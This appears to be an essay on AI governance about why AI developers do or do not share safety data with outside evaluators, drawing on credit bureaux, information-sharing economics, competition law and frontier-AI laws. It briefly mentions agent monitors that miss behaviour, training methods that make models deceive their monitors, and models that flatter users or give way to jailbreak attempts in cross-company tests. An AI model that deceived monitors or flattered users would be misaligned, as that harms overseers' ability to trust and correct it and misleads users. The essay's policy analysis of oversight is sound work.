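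Privacy law explains some of the other restrictions. The data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had come from an app made by an academic, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices. Facebook therefore had good reason to be slow and careful with Social Science One, and to keep raw data from outsiders in 2020. Privacy is a much weaker explanation for closing CrowdTangle or ending free access to Twitter data, since both mainly covered posts that anyone could already read.

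Twitter most likely ended its separate service for academics because of money and the change of owner. Under Musk, the company had large debts and falling advertising income, and the new charges applied to businesses and hobbyists as well as academics. Musk also blamed bots for abusing free access. Cost alone doesn't explain the decision, because Twitter could have charged academics what the service cost to run. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical research about it. The lawsuit suggests that X disliked such findings, but it came after the decision on access, so it doesn't show what caused that decision.

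So damaging findings probably contributed to one withdrawal, may have contributed to another, and do not explain the faulty dataset. The small penalty for withdrawing is a more consistent factor. Academics using Twitter's data had no contract that a new owner had to honour, and CrowdTangle's users could do little but protest. Meta did offer researchers a replacement for CrowdTangle, when European law already required large platforms to give them some data. Twitter ended free access a few months before that duty applied.

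The airlines that owned reservation systems had at least as much reason to dislike fair results, but they kept listing their rivals because every booking earned them a fee and travel agents wanted a full choice of flights. They biased the display toward their own flights instead. A host that gains from sharing will therefore probably keep sharing and try to influence the results, while one that gains little is more likely to stop.

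AI developers are probably more like the airlines at present. They get useful fault reports from evaluators, which social media companies rarely got from academics, and several have promised the public that outside assessment will continue. They are therefore more likely to gradually limit the questions evaluators can ask and the records and staff they can consult than to end access abruptly, and the public would find gradual limits harder to notice. Evaluators could make these limits visible by publishing a short account after every round, in the same format each time, of what they asked for, what they received and what the developer refused.

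## How does competition between developers change their willingness to share?

A public record of what a developer showed its evaluators would also reach its rivals. The harm a disclosure does to the developer depends on whether evaluators, the public or rivals learn of it. An evaluator that learns a company's monitors miss a certain kind of agent behaviour can help repair them. If the public learns of the flaw, some customers may switch to a rival, although the rival gains little technical knowledge. By contrast, few customers care about a new training method, but a rival could copy it.

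An evaluator doesn't sell models, so a developer's main competitive worry is that its data will leak from the evaluator to rival developers. Even a suspected leak can end an arrangement. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, of passing NGSS's reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. NGSS cut its ties with CERT, according to Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*.

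### When rivals keep exchanging ideas

Engineers at competing firms in Silicon Valley have long exchanged technical ideas, although each idea may help the other firm win customers. Economists have explained this with a model in which ideas build on one another. Two firms take turns. Each idea lowers a firm's costs, and a firm can think of the next idea only if the other has honestly told it the last one. Three quantities decide whether the exchange continues:

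- p is the chance that the listener comes up with a further idea.
- v is the value of each new idea compared with the one before, between 0 and 1.
- c is the share of customers for whom both firms compete.

Suppose a firm has just had an idea worth 1. If it stays silent, it gains 1, because it is now ahead of its rival everywhere. If it shares the idea, it has no advantage with the contested customers and earns only on the remaining 1 − c. But it can also expect more ideas in return, so the total value of the exchange is 1 + pv + (pv)² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − pv). Sharing is at least as good as silence when (1 − c)/(1 − pv) is no lower than 1, or, rearranged:

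pv ≥ c

If p is 0.5 and v is 0.95, the firms keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. If the listener can come up with the next idea without hearing the last one, honest exchange breaks down completely, because a firm could mislead its rival and still receive the rival's ideas. The rival would discover the lie only after the conversation ended.

In the model, the best ideas also stay in small groups, because a firm that moves on to a conversation with a new firm has to share everything it has learned so far in the hope of one more idea. With the same p and v, and a 10% overlap in customers, a firm will start a second conversation only if the first produced six ideas or fewer.

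Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, since a business can often switch from one company's model to another's. If two developers had a customer overlap of 80%, they would exchange ideas for better models only if p and v were both very high. A developer loses less by sharing safety ideas if those ideas win fewer customers. Sharing with an evaluator is easier still, because an evaluator doesn't compete for customers. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the evaluator leaks an idea to such a rival, the expected loss is roughly the same as from sharing it with a developer whose customer overlap is 8%.

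*Quid pro quo* (Blume and Park, 2022) shows that two parties can exchange information even when one is certain to lose whenever the other learns the truth. A party may disclose something because it expects a disclosure in return or can learn from the rival's reaction. They generally have to take turns, revealing a little at a time. Two developers that don't trust each other might therefore begin with tests of models already public, and move on to unreleased models only if both have kept to the terms.

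### Why the theories disagree

Other economic models predict no sharing at all. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) describes firms that each have their own estimate of demand and decide how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, every firm keeps its estimate secret. If all firms know that demand is high, they all produce more and push down the price, so the knowledge is worth less to each of them. The result can be reversed if firms choose prices instead of quantities, because a rival that learns of high demand then raises its price, which leaves more customers for the firm that shared its estimate.

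Raith (1996) built a general model that includes virtually all of the earlier ones as special cases, and found that a few principles explain their apparently conflicting results. The results depend on whether the information concerns something that affects every firm, such as demand, or only one, such as its costs. They also depend on whether a firm responds to a rival's move, such as a price rise, with a similar move or the opposite one. These models usually assume that each firm shares with all its rivals or none. A later survey with the same title as Gal-Or's paper, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, also covers agreements between pairs of firms, which make the shared information a "club" good that outsiders cannot use.

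Gal-Or's later work with Ghose is closer to AI safety because the firms share information about security breaches. In their model, two firms decide how much to spend on security and how much to tell an information-sharing body, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers away. But sharing also makes its rival more secure and more attractive to customers, so the rival can raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own.

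Their example becomes simple if a leak hurts only the firm whose breach it reveals. For a given level of security spending, the best level of sharing, s, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then:

s = b·r·t / (4·a·m)

Here b measures how readily customers swap one product for the other, and a measures how sensitive they are to a firm's own price. r is the benefit that a firm's disclosures bring its rival, t is the firm's spending on security, and m is how steeply the harm from leaks rises. If a and m are both 1 and r·t is 2, raising b from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles sharing from 0.2 to 0.4. Stronger competition, meaning more similar products, therefore leads to more sharing. But greater sensitivity to price and a greater risk of leaks both reduce sharing.

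The result depends on r being positive. If one firm's disclosures reduce demand for the other's product, neither shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that larger firms share more, and that firms acting in their own interest share less than would be best for society.

Disclosure may well have this positive effect in AI, because a break-in by one company's agents can make customers afraid of every company's agents. The assumption about prices fits less well. Developers also compete to release the most capable model first, and a rival that becomes more secure has no obvious reason to slow down. The theory therefore gives different answers for different kinds of AI safety data:

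| What a developer might share | What happens if rivals or customers learn it | Likely effect of stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that works on several companies' safeguards | Rivals close the same gap but learn little about building a better model | Small, and sharing may increase |
| A method of testing for dangerous behaviour | Rivals can improve on it | Depends on whether they share the improvements |
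| A fault in the developer's own product | Customers may switch | Less sharing with the public |
| Training methods and computing figures | Rivals may catch up faster | Less sharing with anyone who might leak |

### How lenders came to share with their rivals

Credit bureaux are a long-running test of these theories, because the lenders that pool borrowers' records also compete for those borrowers. In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1991, journal version 1993), Jappelli and Pagano argued that lenders gain most from sharing when many applicants are strangers to them, and gain less when sharing would let competitors take their existing customers. Each lender that joins also makes the pool more useful to the next. Among the countries they compared, sharing was widespread in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where people moved often and borrowed a lot, and minimal in Belgium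 and Italy, where people moved and borrowed less.

Country comparisons can't show why a particular lender joins a credit bureau. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) studies PayNet, an American bureau founded in 2001 that covers loans and leases for business equipment such as trucks and copiers. Before PayNet, lenders regularly financed small firms without knowing whether those firms had repaid similar loans.

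PayNet required each new member to share its past contracts as well as current and future ones, so the researchers could see how a lender had behaved before it joined. They randomly selected 20,000 borrowers and followed more than 400,000 of their contracts between 1998 and 2014, with 218 lenders that joined at different times. They measured competition by how often borrowers switched lenders. A low rate suggested that the existing lender knew things about its borrowers that outsiders did not.

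Lenders with little to protect joined the credit bureau first. The average wait before joining was 5.2 years, but a lender joined about a year and a half earlier if the rate at which borrowers switched lenders in its home market was one standard deviation higher. Lenders also joined earlier if borrowers rarely switched in the markets they might enter, since the bureau's records would help them judge unfamiliar borrowers there. The early members were mostly large lenders that relied on statistical models. Smaller and more specialised lenders, which had more private knowledge to lose, joined later.

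The first members had to share before they knew what they would get back. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, said at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". As more lenders joined, staying out became expensive:

- Once another lender had put a borrower's record in the bureau, the chance that the borrower left a non-member rose by 0.7 percentage points a quarter, nearly a quarter of the usual rate.
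- When membership in its markets doubled, a non-member lost about an eighth of its market share.
- The proportion of a non-member's borrowers who were behind on payments rose by half a percentage point, which suggests that it was losing some of its better customers.

Non-members with high switching rates joined faster as the bureau grew. The study is strong evidence about when lenders join, but it includes only lenders that eventually joined, so it can't show how many stayed out for good or whether they suffered.

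PayNet also limited what rivals could learn. Members could buy a report on a borrower, but the report didn't name the other lenders, and members couldn't download records in bulk. PayNet collected data directly from lenders' own systems, checked it against other sources and expelled members that misreported.

### Making members give what they get

Many credit pools share data only with members that contribute it, a rule the US cyber-threat exchange lacked. Global Credit Data, a non-profit owned by more than 55 banks, runs its databases on this "give to get" basis, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (2022). Members that supply good data receive detailed data from the others.

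Australia's rules for sharing consumer credit data are more exact. *Draft Determination* (2020), by the ACCC, the country's competition regulator, describes an agreement under which a lender can receive data only up to the level it supplies. A lender that reports only missed payments and bankruptcies, for example, can't see other lenders' records of regular repayments. Lenders must also give the same data to every credit bureau they use, and the agreement sets penalties for members that break the rules.

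Australia's credit reporting scheme has grown from 49 participating organisations in 2020 to 137, according to figures from the industry body behind it, cited in MPA's *Credit reporting framework draws broad lender support ahead of review*. Reciprocity probably explains only part of this growth, because Australia has also made some credit reporting mandatory. ASIC, its financial regulator, manages the exemptions.

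AI developers could adopt a similar rule for safety incidents. A company that reported only attacks by outsiders would see only its rivals' reports of such attacks. To see their reports of misbehaviour by their own agents, it would have to report misbehaviour by its own. The rule would be harder to enforce than in credit, where lenders report thousands of similar payments and a bureau can spot gaps. Serious AI incidents are few and differ from one another, so a developer could submit trivial incidents and withhold the important ones. Someone would need to check the developers' own logs, as PayNet does with lenders' systems.

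The pressure to join would also be weaker in AI. A lender outside PayNet lost good borrowers because its competitors knew more about them. A developer that refuses outside evaluation loses customers only if those customers choose models partly on safety, and there is little evidence yet of how many do. A developer would also be sharing information about its own conduct, whereas a lender mainly shares information about its borrowers' conduct.

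### How competition reduces sharing

Competition affects AI evaluation most clearly by reducing the time available for testing. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when it had previously given them several months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made the work more efficient. These improvements may speed up standard tests, but they don't help much with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Short tests continued in 2026, when SecureBio had four days with Astra.

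Companies can also make their safety rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, one company's weaker safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs.

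Competition also keeps comparisons between developers out of reports, as in METR's report on four companies. A fault that every developer has does limited commercial harm to any one of them, but if a report shows that only one has it, salespeople at the others can use the report against that developer. A developer may therefore accept a harsh report on the whole industry more readily than a mild one that ranks it last.

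The fear of losing a technical lead mostly affects what reaches the public. It didn't stop Anthropic from showing METR the evidence behind the November report, but it was one reason for the heavy redactions.

### When one developer matches another

Competition can also push developers to share more. When Anthropic pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman promised almost immediately that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies were under pressure after the summer's incidents, but Altman presented his promise as matching Anthropic's, so Anthropic's pledge clearly influenced at least when he made it.

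The earlier model of staying or leaving helps explain why a developer might follow a rival, because the penalty for leaving, X, depends on what other developers do. One more refusal attracts little attention if all the others refuse outside evaluation, but a developer that refuses when its main rival accepts may seem to be hiding something. The following example uses the same invented numbers as before, with a gain of 4 from each future round, a weight of 0.8 on the next round and a finding that does 30 in damage.

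| | The rival keeps sharing | The rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving (X) | 15 | 0 |
| Largest damage accepted | 31 | 16 |
| Decision | Stays | Leaves |

In this example, each developer wants to share only if the other does, so the two companies can settle into either both sharing or both withholding. A public pledge by one of them may be enough to move both into sharing. But the arrangement is fragile, because if one developer stopped sharing for reasons of its own, such as a change of management, the other would have reason to stop too.

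Similarly, in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share more when they join an information-sharing body in turn than when they decide simultaneously, because the first commits to a level of sharing and the second responds to it. This requires that the second firm can see that level and that the first cannot reduce it later. Anthropic's pledge met neither condition well. Outsiders could see the phrase "employee-level access" but not the files behind it, and a pledge is easier to reduce than a contract. OpenAI could therefore match the words quickly and agree to narrower access later, as it did in November.

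A standard list of terms would make it easier to tell whether one developer's access for evaluators really matches another's. Each developer would state how many evaluators it admitted, for how many weeks, and whether they could interview staff without permission and publish without approval. A rival would then have to offer the same access to claim a match. Developers would compete on something evaluators need, and a company that fell behind would be easy to identify.

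### What developers have shared directly

Developers have also given safety information directly to each other. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards to keep them from blocking the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

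Anthropic and OpenAI each found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but resisted attempts to get around their safety training less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful.

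The exercise fits the theory of gradual exchange. Both sides gave something similar at about the same time, each could build on the other's tests, and neither revealed an unreleased model or a training method. The exercise also partly avoided direct competition. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. An exchange that covered unreleased models would be much stronger evidence that rivals can examine each other.

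Between the joint tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic also said it would still allow access for safety evaluations and performance comparisons, and an OpenAI co-founder said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. The two companies thus kept safety testing separate from ordinary commercial use, at least for a short time. That may be harder if the same prompts can both test a model's safety and help a competitor imitate it.

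In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a broader agreement among all its members, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had agreed to share three kinds of information with each other: exploitable flaws, threats to their systems, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. If one of them discovers a new way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon, for example, it can warn the others before an attacker tries the same method on their models.

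Gal-Or and Ghose's model would predict sharing in the first two categories. The members face some of the same attackers, and an attack on one can damage trust in all of them. The third category is more sensitive because a warning about a dangerous ability may also reveal how far a company's research has progressed. Outsiders can't easily tell how often members use the agreement or what they leave out. The agreement also doesn't give independent evaluators or the public a right to see the information, so rivals may share more with each other without increasing outside scrutiny.

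Competing developers who run a shared data pool may have reasons to keep it small. Each new member brings information but also gains information it can use against the existing members. The pool may therefore stop growing before it includes every developer whose faults could affect the public.

### Chatbot Arena: competing to be tested

Developers sometimes compete to have an outsider test their models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators rank the models by these votes. Developers have strong reasons to keep submitting models, because a high rank is valuable publicity and they can also receive some of the questions and votes.

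*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this had made the ranking unfair. Its researchers, many of them at the AI company Cohere, which also had models on the site, reported that:

- Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before it released Llama 4, and a developer could choose which result to make public;
- Google had received about 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI about 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights had received 29.7% between them;
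- training on the site's data could improve a model's results on similar questions by as much as 112% in relative terms.

Testing many versions and using the best result produces a higher score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points above its true level on average. A developer that tested only one version would not get this advantage.

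The operators, by then called LMArena, replied that any developer could test models before release and that some had chosen to submit more than others. They said the published ranking used new votes on the released model, so an advantage due to chance would fade. They pointed out that the 112% figure came from a separate benchmark on which an AI model, instead of human visitors, judged the answers. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models, since the public couldn't check them.

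The reply is persuasive about luck but much less so about unequal opportunities. New votes will correct a score that was too high by chance, but not the advantage of a company that has used many private tests to learn what visitors like. That company's model really will win more votes. An open invitation also favours companies that can afford to build dozens of versions.

The Llama 4 release showed that a developer could also earn a ranking with a different version of a model from the one it released. In April 2025, Meta announced that one of its Llama 4 models ranked second on LMArena, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. The public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules.

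Competition made developers keen to take part, but it also gave them more reason to shape what the ranking measured. Developers could do the same to a safety ranking if a good score won them customers. An evaluator could reduce the problem by allowing every developer the same small number of private tests and publishing how many each used. It would also need to check that the version it tested is the one the developer sells.

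### What competition law allows

Agreements between rivals can break competition law even if they are meant to improve safety. Regulators mainly worry that companies will use shared information to keep prices high or limit what they sell. They might worry about security information too, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing it raises profits partly by letting both firms charge more.

American courts distinguish exchanging information from agreeing on how to act on it. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute, a trade association whose members announced their prices in advance. The Court objected mainly to the steps members took to make everyone keep to those prices, not to the announcements themselves. By the same reasoning, two AI developers could probably warn each other about an attack on their models with little legal risk. An agreement to delay their next models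 until both had passed an evaluation would be riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. A developer that decides on its own to match a rival's public promise has not made an agreement with that rival.

The antitrust risk also depends on what information developers share. Lists of attacks reveal little about future prices or products, while release dates, computing budgets and customer numbers reveal a lot. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause problems, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act later added an exemption for it. Neither the statement nor the exemption clearly covers other AI safety information, such as evidence that a training method makes models deceive their monitors.

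A neutral evaluator can lower the risk by collecting each company's information separately and sharing only combined results. But there may be too few developers for combined results to conceal each one's information. For many years, American health care guidelines gave some protection to surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic came from at least five organisations, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data behind it. The guidelines never applied to AI, and the authorities withdrew them in 2023. METR's exercise would have failed the test because it included only four developers.

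Australia lets companies ask the competition regulator, the ACCC, for advance permission to do things that might break competition law. The rules that require lenders and credit bureaux to exchange data could have broken it, because these companies compete with each other. The ACCC first authorised the rules in 2015, after weighing the harm to competition against the public benefit. In 2020 it concluded that they probably helped competition, because smaller lenders could judge borrowers more accurately and enter the market more easily. It renewed the authorisation until 31 December 2026, and the industry body has asked it to let the scheme continue. A similar procedure could help AI developers, since their lawyers would know before the first exchange what was allowed. The regulator could also require them to admit smaller developers to the scheme on fair terms.

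Competition law can also stop a company from keeping useful data from its rivals. The credit bureau Equifax had made an agreement that barred a processor of pension contributions from sharing payroll and pension data with others. In December 2025 the ACCC accepted Equifax's court-enforceable promise not to make new agreements that shut its competitors out of such data (Partis, 2025, *ACCC rebukes credit bureau for barring competitors access to super, payroll data*). A developer that paid a leading evaluator to work only for it might face a similar objection, especially if its rivals could find nobody else with the same skills. Narrower limits on individual researchers, meant to protect confidential information, would be easier to justify.

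## Can law keep the data flowing when goodwill ends?

Competition law limits what developers may share with each other but doesn't require them to share anything with an outside evaluator, and few other laws do. In the model of staying or leaving, a law can raise X, the penalty for leaving. The legal instruments that existed or were under discussion in December 2026 differ greatly in how much they raise it.

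### Agreements a developer can leave

UK AISI and CAISI have no power to demand a model before its release. A developer that stops supplying them pays no fine, though it loses their help in finding faults and may lose some goodwill.

The US government made a more formal offer in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocates, asked the White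 House to publish the framework. If the terms are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept to them, so a developer that breaks them risks little, even to its reputation.

The White House Accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is at least public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the internal and external reports. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and decide what that evaluator sees. A signatory could claim to have kept its word by commissioning one narrow check a year, and the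 Accord sets no penalty for commissioning none.

### State laws: documents first, audits later

California's frontier AI law of 2025 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to give outside evaluators access.

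California legislators introduced two further bills in 2025, neither of which became law that year. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that refused certification would only have gone without that defence. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them, but it would not have given auditors a right of access to developers' data.

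Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year and give it "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and may forbid it to take notes or make copies.

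Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe their nature and the reason for them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

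The audit also covers less than an evaluation does. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements and follows its own safety framework, and can do so without testing a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. If a company writes "METR will examine every new model before release" into its framework, that voluntary promise becomes a legal duty, so a careful lawyer would advise vaguer wording.

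The penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Act doesn't separately punish withholding material from the auditor, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that the required audit had not taken place. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids payment that depends on the results and any financial interest between the two, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, a weakness that Gujarat's old audit system shared.

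### The EU can demand the model itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

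The Code allows "appropriate" access to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own access levels. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in ability, and white-box access would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation results. The scale is sensible, but it is their interpretation of the Code. A developer that wanted to offer little access could describe its new model as a minor update.

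Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

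This is the strongest power over frontier models that any of these instruments has put into force, but it belongs to the Commission. METR or Apollo Research could use it only if the Commission appointed them, and the Commission must protect the developer's trade secrets. The Act's duties generally apply to models placed on the European market, so the power may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though much of what embedded evaluators examined in 2026 was internal use.

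### The proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year, much as in Illinois, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce.

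The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. The bill deals with several of the weaknesses in the voluntary agreements:

- The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and withholding them is itself a violation.
- The IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report.
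- It submits a report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot read it first and then withdraw.
- An official can review a redaction that seems too broad, and the government can see the unredacted report.

Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this design to detailed technical standards because licensed organisations can change their methods as models change. But this flexibility also allows an IVO to use undemanding methods, which might attract more clients because developers pick their own IVO and the bill sets no minimum contract term. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the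 IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. That would discourage leniency, but only after a failure has come to light.

The bill was far from becoming law in December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to House committees on 23 July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

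In the new Congress, Democrats will control both houses under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. Virginia has already told officials to study whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work there.

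Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would send models to the government instead of to private evaluators. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give it to the National Security Agency (NSA), along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. The public might learn very little from them, even though the agency could learn a great deal.

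The possible fines under these instruments differ widely. The figures below are for a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue that refuses access for a year.

| Instrument | Refusal | Maximum fine for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with UK AISI or CAISI; White House Accord | No access for the institute or evaluator | None |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | No annual audit | $1 million, or $3 million after a first violation |
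| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Withholding records from an IVO | $365 million |
| EU AI Act | No access for a Commission evaluation | $600 million |

The FRONTIER figure assumes one continuing violation. A court or regulator might impose much less than the maximum under any of these laws, and the American bill would also let the attorney general seek an injunction. For a company of this size, the Illinois fine is smaller than the cost of many evaluations, so a developer would obey that law to protect its reputation, or because breaking the law is more serious than declining a voluntary request.

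### What happened when the EU compelled platforms to share

The EU's Digital Services Act has required social media companies to share data with outside researchers since 2023, so it gives some idea of how compelled access works. Article 40 of the Act has two routes. The simpler one covers data that anyone can already see on a platform. The other covers internal data, and has the following steps:

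1. A researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator. The application must disclose who funds the work, show that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and explain why the study needs it. The study must concern systemic risks in the EU.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, within 80 working days, whether to send the platform a formal request.
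3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
4. The regulator decides on the changes within another 15 days. The researcher must eventually make the results public free of charge.

On paper, this removes most of the platform control that weakened Meta's 2020 election study. The platform doesn't choose the researcher or the question. A trade secret is a reason to find another way to share the data, but it doesn't automatically block access. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which would have helped the academics in the Meta study, who relied on the company's staff to tell them what data existed.

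The Act became law in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, after the Commission had written the detailed rules. A researcher who applied that day might have waited until late February 2026 for the regulator's decision. That wait is tolerable for a study of how a platform affects elections, but AI evaluators who want to test a model before its release often have less than 20 working days for the whole evaluation.

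The duty to share public data has a longer but poor record. In February 2025 the non-profit Democracy Reporting International obtained a Berlin court order requiring X to provide public data on the coming German election. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when the election took place. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data.

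On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. The decision covered researchers' access to data as well as X's paid verification badges and advertising database. The Commission found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. X had 90 working days to propose a remedy. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, so a researcher whom X turned away when the case opened waited two years for a decision and still had no data. American officials condemned the fine as an attack on American companies, and the Commission could expect the same reaction if it fined an American AI developer.

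Article 40 has so far shown that a law can create a right to data long before anyone can use it well. It has also given researchers a right that a change of owner cannot take away, which academics did not have when Twitter ended their free access in 2023. But a regulator had to enforce that right, and the companies could comply slowly or badly in the meantime.

### Does compulsion put an end to candour?

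The record under Article 40 supports the main objection to compulsory access, that companies do only what the law demands. None of the laws above requires a company to encourage its staff to talk to evaluators, as Anthropic does with METR, and a regulator would struggle to check whether an engineer was being helpful. If lawyers took over communication with evaluators, they might limit each answer to the exact question, as Meta's researchers reportedly did with the academics.

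Developers might also worry that voluntary findings will become evidence against them. An evaluator who reads internal logs in a friendly review may record something that a state attorney general later wants. The worry is plausible, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Illinois exempts audit reports and working papers held by the state from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop the state from using them.

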